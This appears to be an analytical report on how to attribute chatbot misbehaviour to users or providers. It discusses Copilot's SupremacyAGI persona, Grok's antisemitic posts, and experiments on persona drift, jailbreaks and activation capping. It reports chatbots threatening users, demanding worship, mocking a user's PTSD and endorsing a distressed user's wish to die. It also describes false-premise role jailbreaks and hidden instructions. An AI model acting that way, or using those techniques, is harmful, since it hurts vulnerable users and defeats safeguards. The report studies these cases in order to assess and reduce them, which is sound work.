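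A little probability shows why completeness matters. Let $h$ be the chance, before looking, that something in the model's input elicited the hostility, and $d$ the chance that the available record would reveal it. If the coder finds nothing, the remaining chance of elicitation is

$$P(\text{elicited} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d) + (1-h)}$$

Suppose $h$ is 30%. If a cropped screenshot would reveal elicitation only one time in five, finding none in it lowers the chance of elicitation only to about 26%. Finding none in a full log with settings, which would reveal it nine times in ten, lowers the chance to about 4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true value of $h$. It may well be higher for viral screenshots than for complaints sent privately to a company, because a user who wants attention has a motive to provoke the model and crop the result.

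"Unprompted" should therefore mean that the coder found no elicitation in the record, and the entry should state how complete that record is. The entries for these cases could be short.

| Case | Elicitation found | Record searched |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar quarrel | None; the user corrected an error | Extracts from the user's screenshots |
| India | Swearing and threats of exposure, at an unknown point | Screenshot that starts after the first rude reply |
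| Von Hagen | A forced choice between the rules and his safety | One question and reply, with the wording in some doubt |
| Gemini | None | All twenty shared messages; no account settings or provider log |
| MJ Rathbun | A combative character file; no known order to attack | The owner's anonymous statement, the file and public activity; no private messages |

Coders can make entries of this kind without distrusting users. Reddy's account is credible, and a coder can accept it while noting that nobody outside Google has seen his settings. A gap in the record also does not justify assuming that the user was at fault, since the provider would then benefit from being the only one with the logs.

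The entry should also be dated. During the first days of the matplotlib case, a coder would have found no elicitation, because neither the owner's statement nor the file was public. A dated note of what the coder had searched would have let a later editor add the file without wondering whether the first coder had overlooked it.

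## When companies said users caused it: Copilot in 2024 and Grok in 2025

When a chatbot misbehaves, its provider usually holds the only complete record of what users typed. The provider also has an interest in blaming users, because a provoked reply looks like less of a fault in the product and misuse can be a defence in court. In 2023, Microsoft suggested that users had "provoked" some of Bing's strange replies. Two later claims, about Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, are easier to check than most because users published their prompts or talked to the chatbot in public.

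### The SupremacyAGI prompt

In February 2024, people on Reddit and X shared a prompt that turned Copilot, formerly Bing Chat, into a domineering character called SupremacyAGI. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reproduces the prompt, in which the user asks whether they can still call the chatbot "Copilot". The user says they dislike its new name, SupremacyAGI, and dislike being "legally required" to answer its questions and worship it. They would feel more comfortable "as equals and friends".

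Taken literally, the prompt is a request for friendship, and Copilot refused it. Typical replies insisted on the new name, claimed mastery over the user and threatened anyone who objected. But the prompt also presents an invented name, legal duty and act of worship as facts. The model could either correct these claims or continue the text as if they were true, in which case the chatbot would be a tyrant. According to Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's evil twin SupremacyAGI*, some replies cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024", giving a title to the law that the prompt had only implied. The character is therefore an elicited persona, even though its replies contradict the literal request.

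Microsoft called the prompt "an exploit, not a feature", according to Inquirer's *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona*. That description is mostly fair, because nobody would type this message by accident, and people who pasted it in after seeing the results knew what to expect. The prompt did not work every time. One user quoted by Creative Bloq needed "a few tries". When a reporter tried it for IBTimes UK's *Users Report Terrifying Responses from Microsoft's Copilot, Raising Alarm Bells*, Copilot gave a friendly, ordinary answer, either by chance or because Microsoft had already blocked the prompt.

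Calling the prompt an exploit still doesn't absolve Microsoft of responsibility. The prompt had circulated on Reddit for at least a month before the press noticed, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft says its Copilot AI was exploited into demanding humans worship it*, and Microsoft then fixed the problem within days. People often misremember things and ask ordinary questions with false premises, so a provider has good reason to train its chatbot to correct them.

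### Colin Fraser's conversation

Around the same time, the data scientist Colin Fraser published a conversation in which he had asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested in the same reply that he might not. In another conversation, posted on Reddit, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause extreme pain. Copilot used several and expressed indifference to the user's condition.

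In response to these reports, Microsoft said that the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and that people would not encounter it "when using the service as intended" (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*). Fraser said there had been nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about his method.

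The full conversation doesn't completely support either side. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* reviews it and finds that Fraser once asked more than two dozen questions in a single message, apparently to confuse the chatbot. Another of his messages implied that Copilot had already identified itself as the Joker, the Batman villain, although he had never asked about the character. Fraser's denial is hard to accept for that message, because it used the SupremacyAGI technique on a small scale, giving the model a role to play through a false premise.

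But Copilot misbehaved before any of this could have affected it. Fraser began by asking it not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks. Copilot promised not to, but used them in all six of its replies and taunted him about it. Gizmodo considers the chatbot erratic from the start.

The question about suicide did not ask for cruelty or supply a character, and some people who type it will mean it. If Fraser sent the Joker message first, it probably made a cruel reply more likely, and a coder should record it as a contributing cause. If he sent it afterwards, it could not have affected that reply. Either way, his messages supplied much less than the SupremacyAGI prompt did, so Microsoft's description fits his conversation much less well.

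### A reporter's test of the emoji request

For *‘Take this as a threat’*, Digital Trends reporter Jacob Roach tried the Reddit prompt 20 or more times, varying the wording. He used Copilot's Creative mode, which tended to include a lot of emojis. When Copilot ended its first paragraph with an emoji, the rest of the reply became hostile or erratic; otherwise, it closed the conversation and asked for a new topic. Roach also asked it to avoid commas, or to answer only in exclamation marks, and it did surprisingly well. When he mentioned "great distress" instead of PTSD, Copilot still used emojis but was more apologetic.

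These results suggest that Copilot's hostile replies followed from its own first slip. Creative mode made emojis likely, so the user was asking for something Copilot was poor at. After one slip, the conversation showed an assistant that had just hurt someone who had begged it not to, and either a cruel reply or an apologetic one was a plausible continuation. Roach did not test this explanation, but it accounts for the difference between emojis and commas better than a general tendency towards hostility does.

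Roach concedes that he was trying to break Copilot and that normal users shouldn't encounter such replies. The original Reddit message also looks contrived, since it contained emojis itself and warned that three of them would be fatal. So Microsoft was probably right that people had designed this prompt to cause trouble. But someone with a real aversion to emojis could sincerely make the same request while using the service as intended. Copilot pointed to help for people with PTSD in only one of Roach's chats.

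Microsoft's statement makes three claims that need different evidence. The first is about how many prompts had this effect, which only Microsoft could count, and it gave no figure. The second is that users meant to bypass the safety systems. Message logs can be evidence of that intent but can't prove it. The third is that ordinary users would not encounter the behaviour. Checking this requires data on how often Copilot did the same thing after ordinary messages, and Microsoft gave no results on that either.

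Davalos and Bass also report that researchers call this technique "prompt injection". The term makes these users' conduct sound more like an attack than it was, because they typed their messages openly instead of hiding instructions in other text.

The OECD's automated monitor made three records of these events that differ on the cause. *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024) attributes SupremacyAGI to malicious manipulation, although many people pasted in the prompt for fun. It also mentions replies to people with PTSD, so it seems to merge the two prompts. *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) states in its summary that prompt injection caused the replies, but notes in its reasoning that at least one user reported harmful replies without it. *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses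 to Users* (2024) presents Microsoft's account as a claim and contrasts it with users' reports of "standard interactions". This record is the most careful about Microsoft's account, but it accepts the users' account too readily, because the best-known conversations were not quite standard.

### Three explanations for Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which owns the social network X. Users can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler, the name of a video game villain. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that X stopped Grok's text replies that afternoon.

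Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave the first explanation the next day. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Grok's Hate Speech Came From It Being 'Too Eager'*, he was replying to someone who claimed that users had prompted the hate speech, and he began with "Exactly". His statement admits a fault in Grok but attributes the manipulation to users.

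Musk soon added a cause on the company's side. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* quotes him blaming a "system prompt regression" that had allowed people to manipulate Grok. A regression is a change that makes software worse, so his explanation implied that Grok had previously been harder to manipulate.

xAI gave the third explanation late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of it. The company said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. It blamed three passages in them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like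 a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said it had found these passages through ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see which removal changes the result. It concluded that the passages made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Willison (2025) quotes the company's phrase for one of the effects, which was to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings".

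This account deserves more weight than Musk's first statement because it names a specific cause and goes against the company's interest, though not entirely. xAI stressed that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports, and it had launched a new model, Grok 4, two days earlier. xAI also gave no rates when it described the results of its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much each passage mattered.

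### Which posts users led

The best-known thread began when a user asked, "Who is this lady?" under a screenshot of a woman in a TikTok video. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reports that Grok gave a name and added a hostile remark about the surname. The identification was apparently wrong. The question was neutral, so on the visible evidence the user did not elicit the remark. CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged its mistake about the woman several times but continued making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

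Grok praised Hitler in reply to a leading question about which 20th-century figure could best handle "this problem". NPR places the question under a post by a far-right figure and takes "this problem" to mean Jewish people. PC Gamer takes it to mean posts that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods. The user had all but asked for Hitler on NPR's reading, whereas on PC Gamer's the question was provocative but Grok introduced much more of the hatred itself. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* lists what appears to be the same Grok post among those that mentioned the woman's supposed name "unprompted". The name may have been unprompted, but a reader could easily think the praise of Hitler was too.

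According to Understanding AI, a user also supplied the name MechaHitler, by asking Grok to choose between it and an antisemitic alternative. The first use of the name was therefore elicited, though Grok still failed by not refusing both. Grok then used the name in other conversations with people who had not offered it. Understanding AI suggests, plausibly but without proof, that attention from users reinforced this behavior, because Grok could read live posts on X and its most shocking replies were attracting the most discussion.

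Some users asked for harmful output outright. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending another Holocaust and that other users prompted it to write violent sexual stories. Some of these stories were about a real man who had not requested anything. Organised baiting was also predictable. WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) describes the earlier case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users of the forum 4chan flooded Tay with racist and antisemitic messages until it repeated them.

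Nobody has published a count of the posts in each group. X deleted many of them, and the surviving screenshots over-represent the worst ones. *No Grok No*, a commentary from the following day, assumes that people had cherry-picked and partly engineered the examples, and warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions. Even "Who is this lady?" might have had hidden text attached, though no one has produced evidence of it.

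A name that a user had supplied could later reach people who had done nothing to elicit it. A week after the episode, xAI found that Grok 4 sometimes searched the internet when someone asked, "What is your surname?" Willison reports that the search could find the viral MechaHitler meme and lead to a bad answer. This happened because the search function treated old posts as information about the model.

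### Compliance as a design choice

Musk's first explanation and xAI's last one are compatible. Grok was too compliant, partly because xAI had instructed it to match the tone of the people it was answering. The phrase "manipulated by users" describes what happened in some threads but doesn't explain why the manipulation worked so well that day.

Training can have a similar effect. The Irish Times (2025) connects Musk's phrase "too eager to please" with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Companies influence this tendency when they decide which answers to reward. A provider may have good reasons to make a chatbot responsive, since people dislike one that ignores their tone, but the provider has then helped make the chatbot easy to lead.

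Understanding AI reports that the private Grok chatbot on xAI's website did not undergo the same shift as the public version, so the underlying model alone is unlikely to explain the change. The public version differed in its instructions, its access to other people's posts and its audience, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

xAI's account also leaves some posts unexplained. WIRED describes a reply from Sunday 6 July, the day before the update, in which Grok repeated an antisemitic claim about Hollywood. The user had asked whether a "particular group" ran the industry, so the question was leading, but the old instructions were not yet live. The Daily Dot mentions strange posts going back to 5 July. The OECD's record, OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), dates the whole episode to 6 July.

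Another instruction probably contributed to these early replies. That Sunday, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them, and it removed the line on 8 July. *No Grok No* doubts that this line alone could have caused the worst posts, and suggests that extra training may have played a part. It also quotes an observer who noticed that a larger edit had removed warnings to be careful with posts on X. *No Grok No* predates xAI's account of the restored instructions, which partly resolves that doubt for 8 July but not for the weekend.

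Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, explains why reporters could see the Sunday change. In May, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to start publishing its prompts. But the July update added instructions through a different route, and xAI had to run experiments to identify the ones responsible. A published prompt is therefore useful evidence, but it may omit some of the instructions the model received.

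Grok's explanations of its behavior are not evidence of the cause. One generated reply attributed its relaxed filters to Musk's "recent tweaks," but WIRED points out that language models cannot diagnose themselves in this way. The reply may have repeated what people on X were already writing about the update.

### Revising the first attribution

A coder working in July 2025 would have had to change the entry as information came out.

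| Date | New information | Reasonable attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Hateful replies to both neutral and leading questions; the "politically incorrect" instruction | Grok and xAI, with users as a contributing cause in some threads and the instruction as a suspected cause |
| 9 July | Musk's statement that Grok was too compliant | The same, with his statement recorded as a claim by the provider's owner |
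| 12 July | xAI's account of the restored instructions | xAI's instructions as a main cause on 8 July; users as triggers in some threads; earlier posts still open |

Musk's statement on 9 July should have changed the coding only slightly, because it fit Grok's answers to the leading questions people had already seen but did not explain its answers to neutral ones. A coder who had changed the main cause to "users" that day would have had to change it back three days later.

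The AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*, listed as Incident 1146, gives the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". Its description mentions xAI's new content filters but neither the users' prompting nor the changed instructions, although one of the 34 attached reports covers xAI's later account. "Unintentional" is right, since xAI clearly did not want this result. "AI" is defensible given what was known on 8 July. After xAI's account, "Human" would also be defensible, because people at the company wrote the instructions and released the update. In the Dan case, "Human" referred to users, so a total for "Human" doesn't show how often coders blamed users.

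### Testing a claim of provocation

The formula from the start of the report, $E_p(\theta; c, x)$, gives the average strength of a persona $p$ in the replies of a model $\theta$ with instructions $c$ in a situation $x$. "Users provoked it" is a claim about $x$. To test it, someone has to vary each of $x$ and $c$ while keeping the other fixed. The simplest design has four conditions. The percentages below are invented rates of hateful replies.

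| | Neutral messages | Leading messages |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier instructions | 0.1% | 2% |
| Instructions in force during the incident | 3% | 40% |

With these numbers, the provider could truthfully say that leading messages raised the rate from 3% to 40%, and a critic could truthfully say that the new instructions raised it from 2% to 40%. Each factor accounts for nearly all of the increase when the other is present, so neither has a fixed share of the cause. The neutral column shows that the new instructions also raised the rate thirtyfold for users who had provoked nobody.

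A provider's claim would be well supported if the rate were high in both cells for leading messages and close to zero in both cells for neutral ones. SupremacyAGI probably came close to this pattern, although nobody has published the rates for neutral messages. The reports on Grok suggest a pattern closer to the invented table, in which the instructions had a real effect and some replies to neutral questions were hateful.

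Testers first need full logs so that they know what to repeat. For Grok, a log would have to include the earlier posts in the thread, any hidden text, and whatever the system retrieved from X or the web. Under the restored instructions, a hateful thread could determine the tone of Grok's answer to a neutral question. The person asking would not have provoked that tone, even if other users had.

If the behaviour is rare, testers need to send many neutral prompts to detect it or rule it out. If a tester sends $n$ neutral messages and gets no hostile reply, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Twenty clean attempts therefore rule out only rates above roughly 14%, and it takes about 30,000 to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. A reporter can run a small test, as Roach did, but usually only the provider can run one with 30,000 messages. The provider can also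 search its existing logs for hostile replies and check what preceded them.

The instructions the model was running under matter just as much, and outsiders can sometimes recreate them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under several of its past system prompts. By 11 July, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. Because the questions stayed the same, users' wording could not explain the change. The test covered ordinary political opinions and did not recreate the threads on X, so its method is a good one to follow, but its results are only indirect evidence about the hateful posts.

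Tests also have to use the version that misbehaved. Microsoft changed Copilot within days, and after that a normal reply to the old prompt showed only that the fix worked. A provider that wants others to believe its account could save the old instructions and filters before changing them, run both sets of prompts, and publish the rates. It could remove users' names from the logs, or let an independent investigator read them in confidence.

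Without such evidence, almost any question can be called "provocation". When Grok later began praising Musk in absurd terms, he blamed "adversarial prompting". Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that he did not explain how seemingly straightforward questions could be adversarial. A coder could record his statement as the owner's claim and leave the user's causal role undecided until someone publishes the prompts.

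## Experiments on requested and unrequested changes of character

Outsiders can't rerun the Copilot and Grok episodes because the companies have changed both products. But they can run controlled experiments on open models, which anyone can download and whose internals anyone can inspect. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues measured how far such models moved from their usual character, both when a user asked for a different character and when nobody did.

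### Measuring distance from the assistant

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to predict the next word. Lu and colleagues recorded these activations in Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers drew up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 replies per role. A second language model checked which replies were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those. They also averaged the activations from replies to the same questions when the model had a neutral system prompt or none.

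The axis is the difference between the assistant's average and the mean of the role averages:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\bar{a}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average for role $i$, and $R$ is the number of roles the model played fully. The position of a new reply is the projection of its activations onto $v$, which is high when they resemble the assistant's and low when they resemble those of the other characters.

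Any two sets of replies would give some difference, so the researchers checked whether the axis was meaningful by finding the direction in which the roles differed most from one another. In all three models, this direction was close to the axis, with a similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean the same direction. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and ghosts and bards at the other. Inside the models, the characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

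Moving the models' activations along the axis also changes what the models do. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant end and told it to be a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Without the push, it gave its name as Qwen.

### Characters that users requested

Lu and colleagues tested requested changes of character with 1,100 pairs of a jailbreak and a harmful question. Each jailbreak told the model to be someone likely to help, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of replies were harmful. When the models received only the questions, the rate was 0.5% to 4.5%.

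The comparison supports attributing most of these replies to the requested character. It also shows that the safeguards were weak, since they failed about two-thirds of the time even in the most resistant model.

The researchers then tried to hold the models in place with a method they call activation capping. At several layers, they replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

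If the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ is above the threshold $\tau$, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds back the shortfall, so the "cap" actually sets a minimum for how assistant-like the model can be. The researchers set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical value. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a summary for general readers, gives a reduction of roughly 50%. The researchers reported capping results only for Qwen and Llama.

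### Conversations in which nobody asked

To study unrequested changes, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The study included 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophy about AI. The tested models had no system prompt.

The models moved slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range, while in therapy-like and philosophical conversations they drifted well away from it. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, so one odd simulated user is unlikely to have produced it.

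Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models in character. They moved away from that character when users confided distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed them to reflect on themselves. Roose's questions about a shadow self were of this last kind. The coursework questions that preceded Gemini's "Please die" message mostly resemble the requests that kept models in character, so this experiment does little to explain that reply.

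The researchers also tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's next position. They converted 15,000 messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and fitted a regression. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results are consistent with the latest message largely determining the position, since the size of the move also depends on where the previous reply was, which the latest message does little to predict.

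A coder should therefore look closely at the last message before a bad reply, and not assume that a provocative question from an hour earlier explains it. The earlier conversation may still matter, though, because it often shapes the last message. Sydney also kept returning to love even after Roose asked about programming languages, the sort of question that steadied the models in this experiment.

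### From drift to harm

A change of character is not harmful in itself, but Lu and colleagues tested whether it is linked to harmful answers. They gave Qwen, Gemma and Llama a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. They paired each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the scale, the more often the model answered harmfully afterwards, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

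Squaring those figures gives 0.15 to 0.27, so position accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation at most. The particular role also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. Replies close to the assistant end very rarely led to harm.

Every harmful reply in this test answered a harmful question. The result is good evidence that a model out of character refuses less often, but it doesn't establish that a drifting model starts to threaten people unprompted. The longer case studies come closer to showing this, and Lu and colleagues use them to distinguish three sources of drift.

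| Source of drift | Example | Closest term for a coder |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate jailbreak | The user tells Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and it gives unethical advice | Elicited persona |
| Slow escalation by the user | The user insists that Qwen is conscious, and it ends up encouraging the user's delusions | Elicited persona or persona drift, depending on what the user was steering towards |
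| A conversation that goes wrong by itself | A distressed user confides in Llama, which ends up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind | Persona drift, or a spontaneous breakdown if nothing the user wrote steered towards it |

The examples match the sources only approximately, because a real conversation can have more than one source. The distressed user also told Llama that they were growing attached to it, which invited some warmth. But seeking comfort is very different from seeking encouragement to die, and a coder who counted the confiding messages as a request would be blaming the user for needing help.

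In the first example, Qwen moved from the character back towards its usual assistant persona as the user asked for ordinary explanations about trading. When the user then asked about a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time. A jailbreak early in a log is therefore weaker evidence about a reply many messages later, especially if the user has since moved on to ordinary requests.

The researchers replayed the conversations with the models' activations capped. Qwen stopped reinforcing the delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. Because the user messages were the same, the replays are evidence that a change inside the model could have prevented the harm. They do not show whether the provider should have made that change or could have known how to make it at the time.

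### What a coder can use

The three sources are useful as categories because a coder can apply them from a transcript alone. The axis is harder to use because computing a position on it requires access to the model's activations, which only the provider has for ChatGPT or Gemini.

Even with that access, the position measures the model's character, not who is to blame for it. A user who asks for an angel can move the model as far as one who asks for a demon. If a provider trains a model carelessly, a sad message may move it as far as a jailbreak moves a more carefully trained one. The same low position could therefore result from a blameless user and a careless company, or the reverse.

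The evidence also comes from three open models that were below the frontier when the researchers tested them, and none used extended reasoning. People read the simulated conversations to check that they sounded natural, but a model playing a distressed user may still behave differently from a distressed person. Lu and colleagues don't report how often each source of drift occurs in real use, so a coder can't use their categories to decide which source to presume when the log is missing.

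### Ordinary work that changes the character

Later experiments complicate the finding that practical tasks keep models in character. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles, then rejected every answer. Many of the rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored the replies for distress from 0 to 10.

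In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of Gemma 3 27B runs reached a score of 5 or higher. Some replies broke down into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models showed a milder form of the same behaviour, while models from other families reached that score less than 1% of the time. All the models received the same messages, so the difference came from the models themselves.

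Soligo and colleagues traced much of Gemma's distress to post-training. Before it, Gemma was about as prone to distress as two comparable models, Qwen and OLMo. Post-training made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. A short round of further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies then cut Gemma's rate of high-distress replies from 35% to 0.3%. *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (Dhoot, Shah and Africa, 2026) calls the original instability "a natural failure in character training".

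This is probably the clearest experimental case for attributing an unrequested change to the provider, because rejecting a wrong answer is normal use and other companies' models handled it. The result also makes it more plausible that requests for revision helped to set off the Yuanbao insults, but the comparison is loose because Gemma mostly berated itself, while Yuanbao insulted the user.

Long coding sessions can change a model's manner too. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions with coding agents, donated by 29 people. The researchers copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. They compared the answer with one given after the same amount of meaningless filler. A model that denied having preferences after the filler might answer "Python" after the real session.

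On one representative session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like style. The change usually appeared early rather than building up. Sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be agentic work in general rather than anything a particular user said. In a September 2026 update, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly moved.

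This conflicts with the earlier result for coding less than it seems to. Ding and colleagues measured tone and stated preferences, and a model can state a preference for Python without becoming hostile. The size of the effect also depends on which model judges it. Across all 57 sessions, even the direction of the average change differed among five judging models.

Requested characters also drift, usually back towards the model's default. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told four models to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The symptoms tended to fade. Repeating the full instructions reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and corrections aimed at the symptoms that had faded reduced it by 87%, but nothing stopped it altogether. If a requested character is still strong after a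 long conversation, a coder should check whether the user kept renewing the request, as Roose did, or whether the model maintained the character without being reminded.

### Two models talking, with no user

To find out what a model does without a user's influence, researchers connect two copies of it, give them an opening line and let them talk. Many of these conversations settle into an attractor state, a pattern that recurs regardless of the opening line.

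In the best-known example, Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely in 2025. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* quotes the company's finding that 90% to 100% of the conversations turned to consciousness and related philosophy. The conversations then tended to move to mutual gratitude, and later to near-silence and symbols, a pattern Anthropic named "spiritual bliss".

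Other models settle into different patterns. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations that started from five open-ended prompts. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures and frameworks. When the prompt was about climbing, they ended up repeating one sentence about how gyms grade their routes. A system prompt that banned frameworks only delayed them, and by turn 22 they had built a branching decision system. The open model OLMo had no single end state. The pattern can also change between versions of a model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports that the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 and "performativity" for Opus 4.6.

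Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested the idea more formally with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a numerical summary of its content and style. When a model debated itself, its final replies formed a cluster separate from every other model's. The clusters also appeared when the researchers dropped the opposing roles and told both copies simply to discuss the topic, so the debate format did not create them.

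They then paired different models. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 means it ends where its partner would have with a copy of itself, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. When one AI agent misbehaves after talking to another, a coder should therefore record which model it was talking to, since that model may have steered it as a human user does in other cases.

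These experiments offer a baseline for judging how much a user caused a chatbot's behavior. If a model reaches the same strange state from many bland openings with no person present, a user whose conversation reached that state probably did little to cause it. The baseline is imperfect because people seldom write the long, agreeable replies that a second copy of the model does. It may be a better guide to conversations like the end of Roose's, where the chatbot wrote most of the text. Most attractor states are odd but harmless, so their existence doesn't show that a model would become abusive if left alone.

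### A one-off at a hundred million replies

In all these experiments, researchers could produce the behaviour repeatedly, but the Gemini message happened only once, as far as anyone knows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides a better way to think about such a reply than treating it as a fluke that reveals nothing about the system.

They define the elicitation probability of a message $x$ as the chance that a reply to it displays a given behaviour $B$:

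$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim D(x)}[B(o) = 1]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the model's distribution over replies to $x$, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the reply $o$ displays the behaviour and 0 if not. Despite the name, the user need not have asked for anything. A request for a soup recipe has an elicitation probability for threats, and it is presumably tiny. If a product answers $n$ messages, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

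$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

Suppose a chatbot sends a hundred million replies a day, and each has a one in ten million chance of being a threat. The expected number of threats is $10^8 \times 10^{-7} = 10$ a day, or about 3,650 a year. The probability of a day without any is about 0.005%. Yet a tester who sent 10,000 messages would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

Most people who receive such a reply will probably close the window, so the public might hear of one case a year and call it a one-off. But the threats would be a stable property of the system, which would keep producing about ten a day until the provider changed something. Tencent's description of its insult as "a low-probability anomaly" could likewise be true of each reply even if insults occurred daily.

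A single report can't reveal the rate. It could also come from a user who provoked the model in an unusual way. Jones and colleagues point out that the risk is often concentrated in the messages with the highest elicitation probabilities. In the example, there would still be ten threats a day if one message in a thousand had a one in ten thousand chance of producing a threat and the rest had none. Something in those messages would then be raising the odds, and a coder would want to know whether it was goading or something innocent, such as a request for a revision.

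*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The study also sent the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it gave its most predictable reply, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. One person's failure to reproduce a reply is therefore poor evidence that the first user did something special to get it.

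Providers can estimate some of these rates in advance. Jones and colleagues measured the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extrapolated to a larger one. When they used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. They assumed that the test messages resembled the later ones, which is doubtful once users invent new jailbreaks.

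OpenAI has since tried a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI has a new model write the replies in real past conversations, then counts the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company used about 1.3 million conversations across four models and, for GPT-5.4, fixed its predictions before looking at real usage. Because the messages come from ordinary use, the method can measure how often a model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave.

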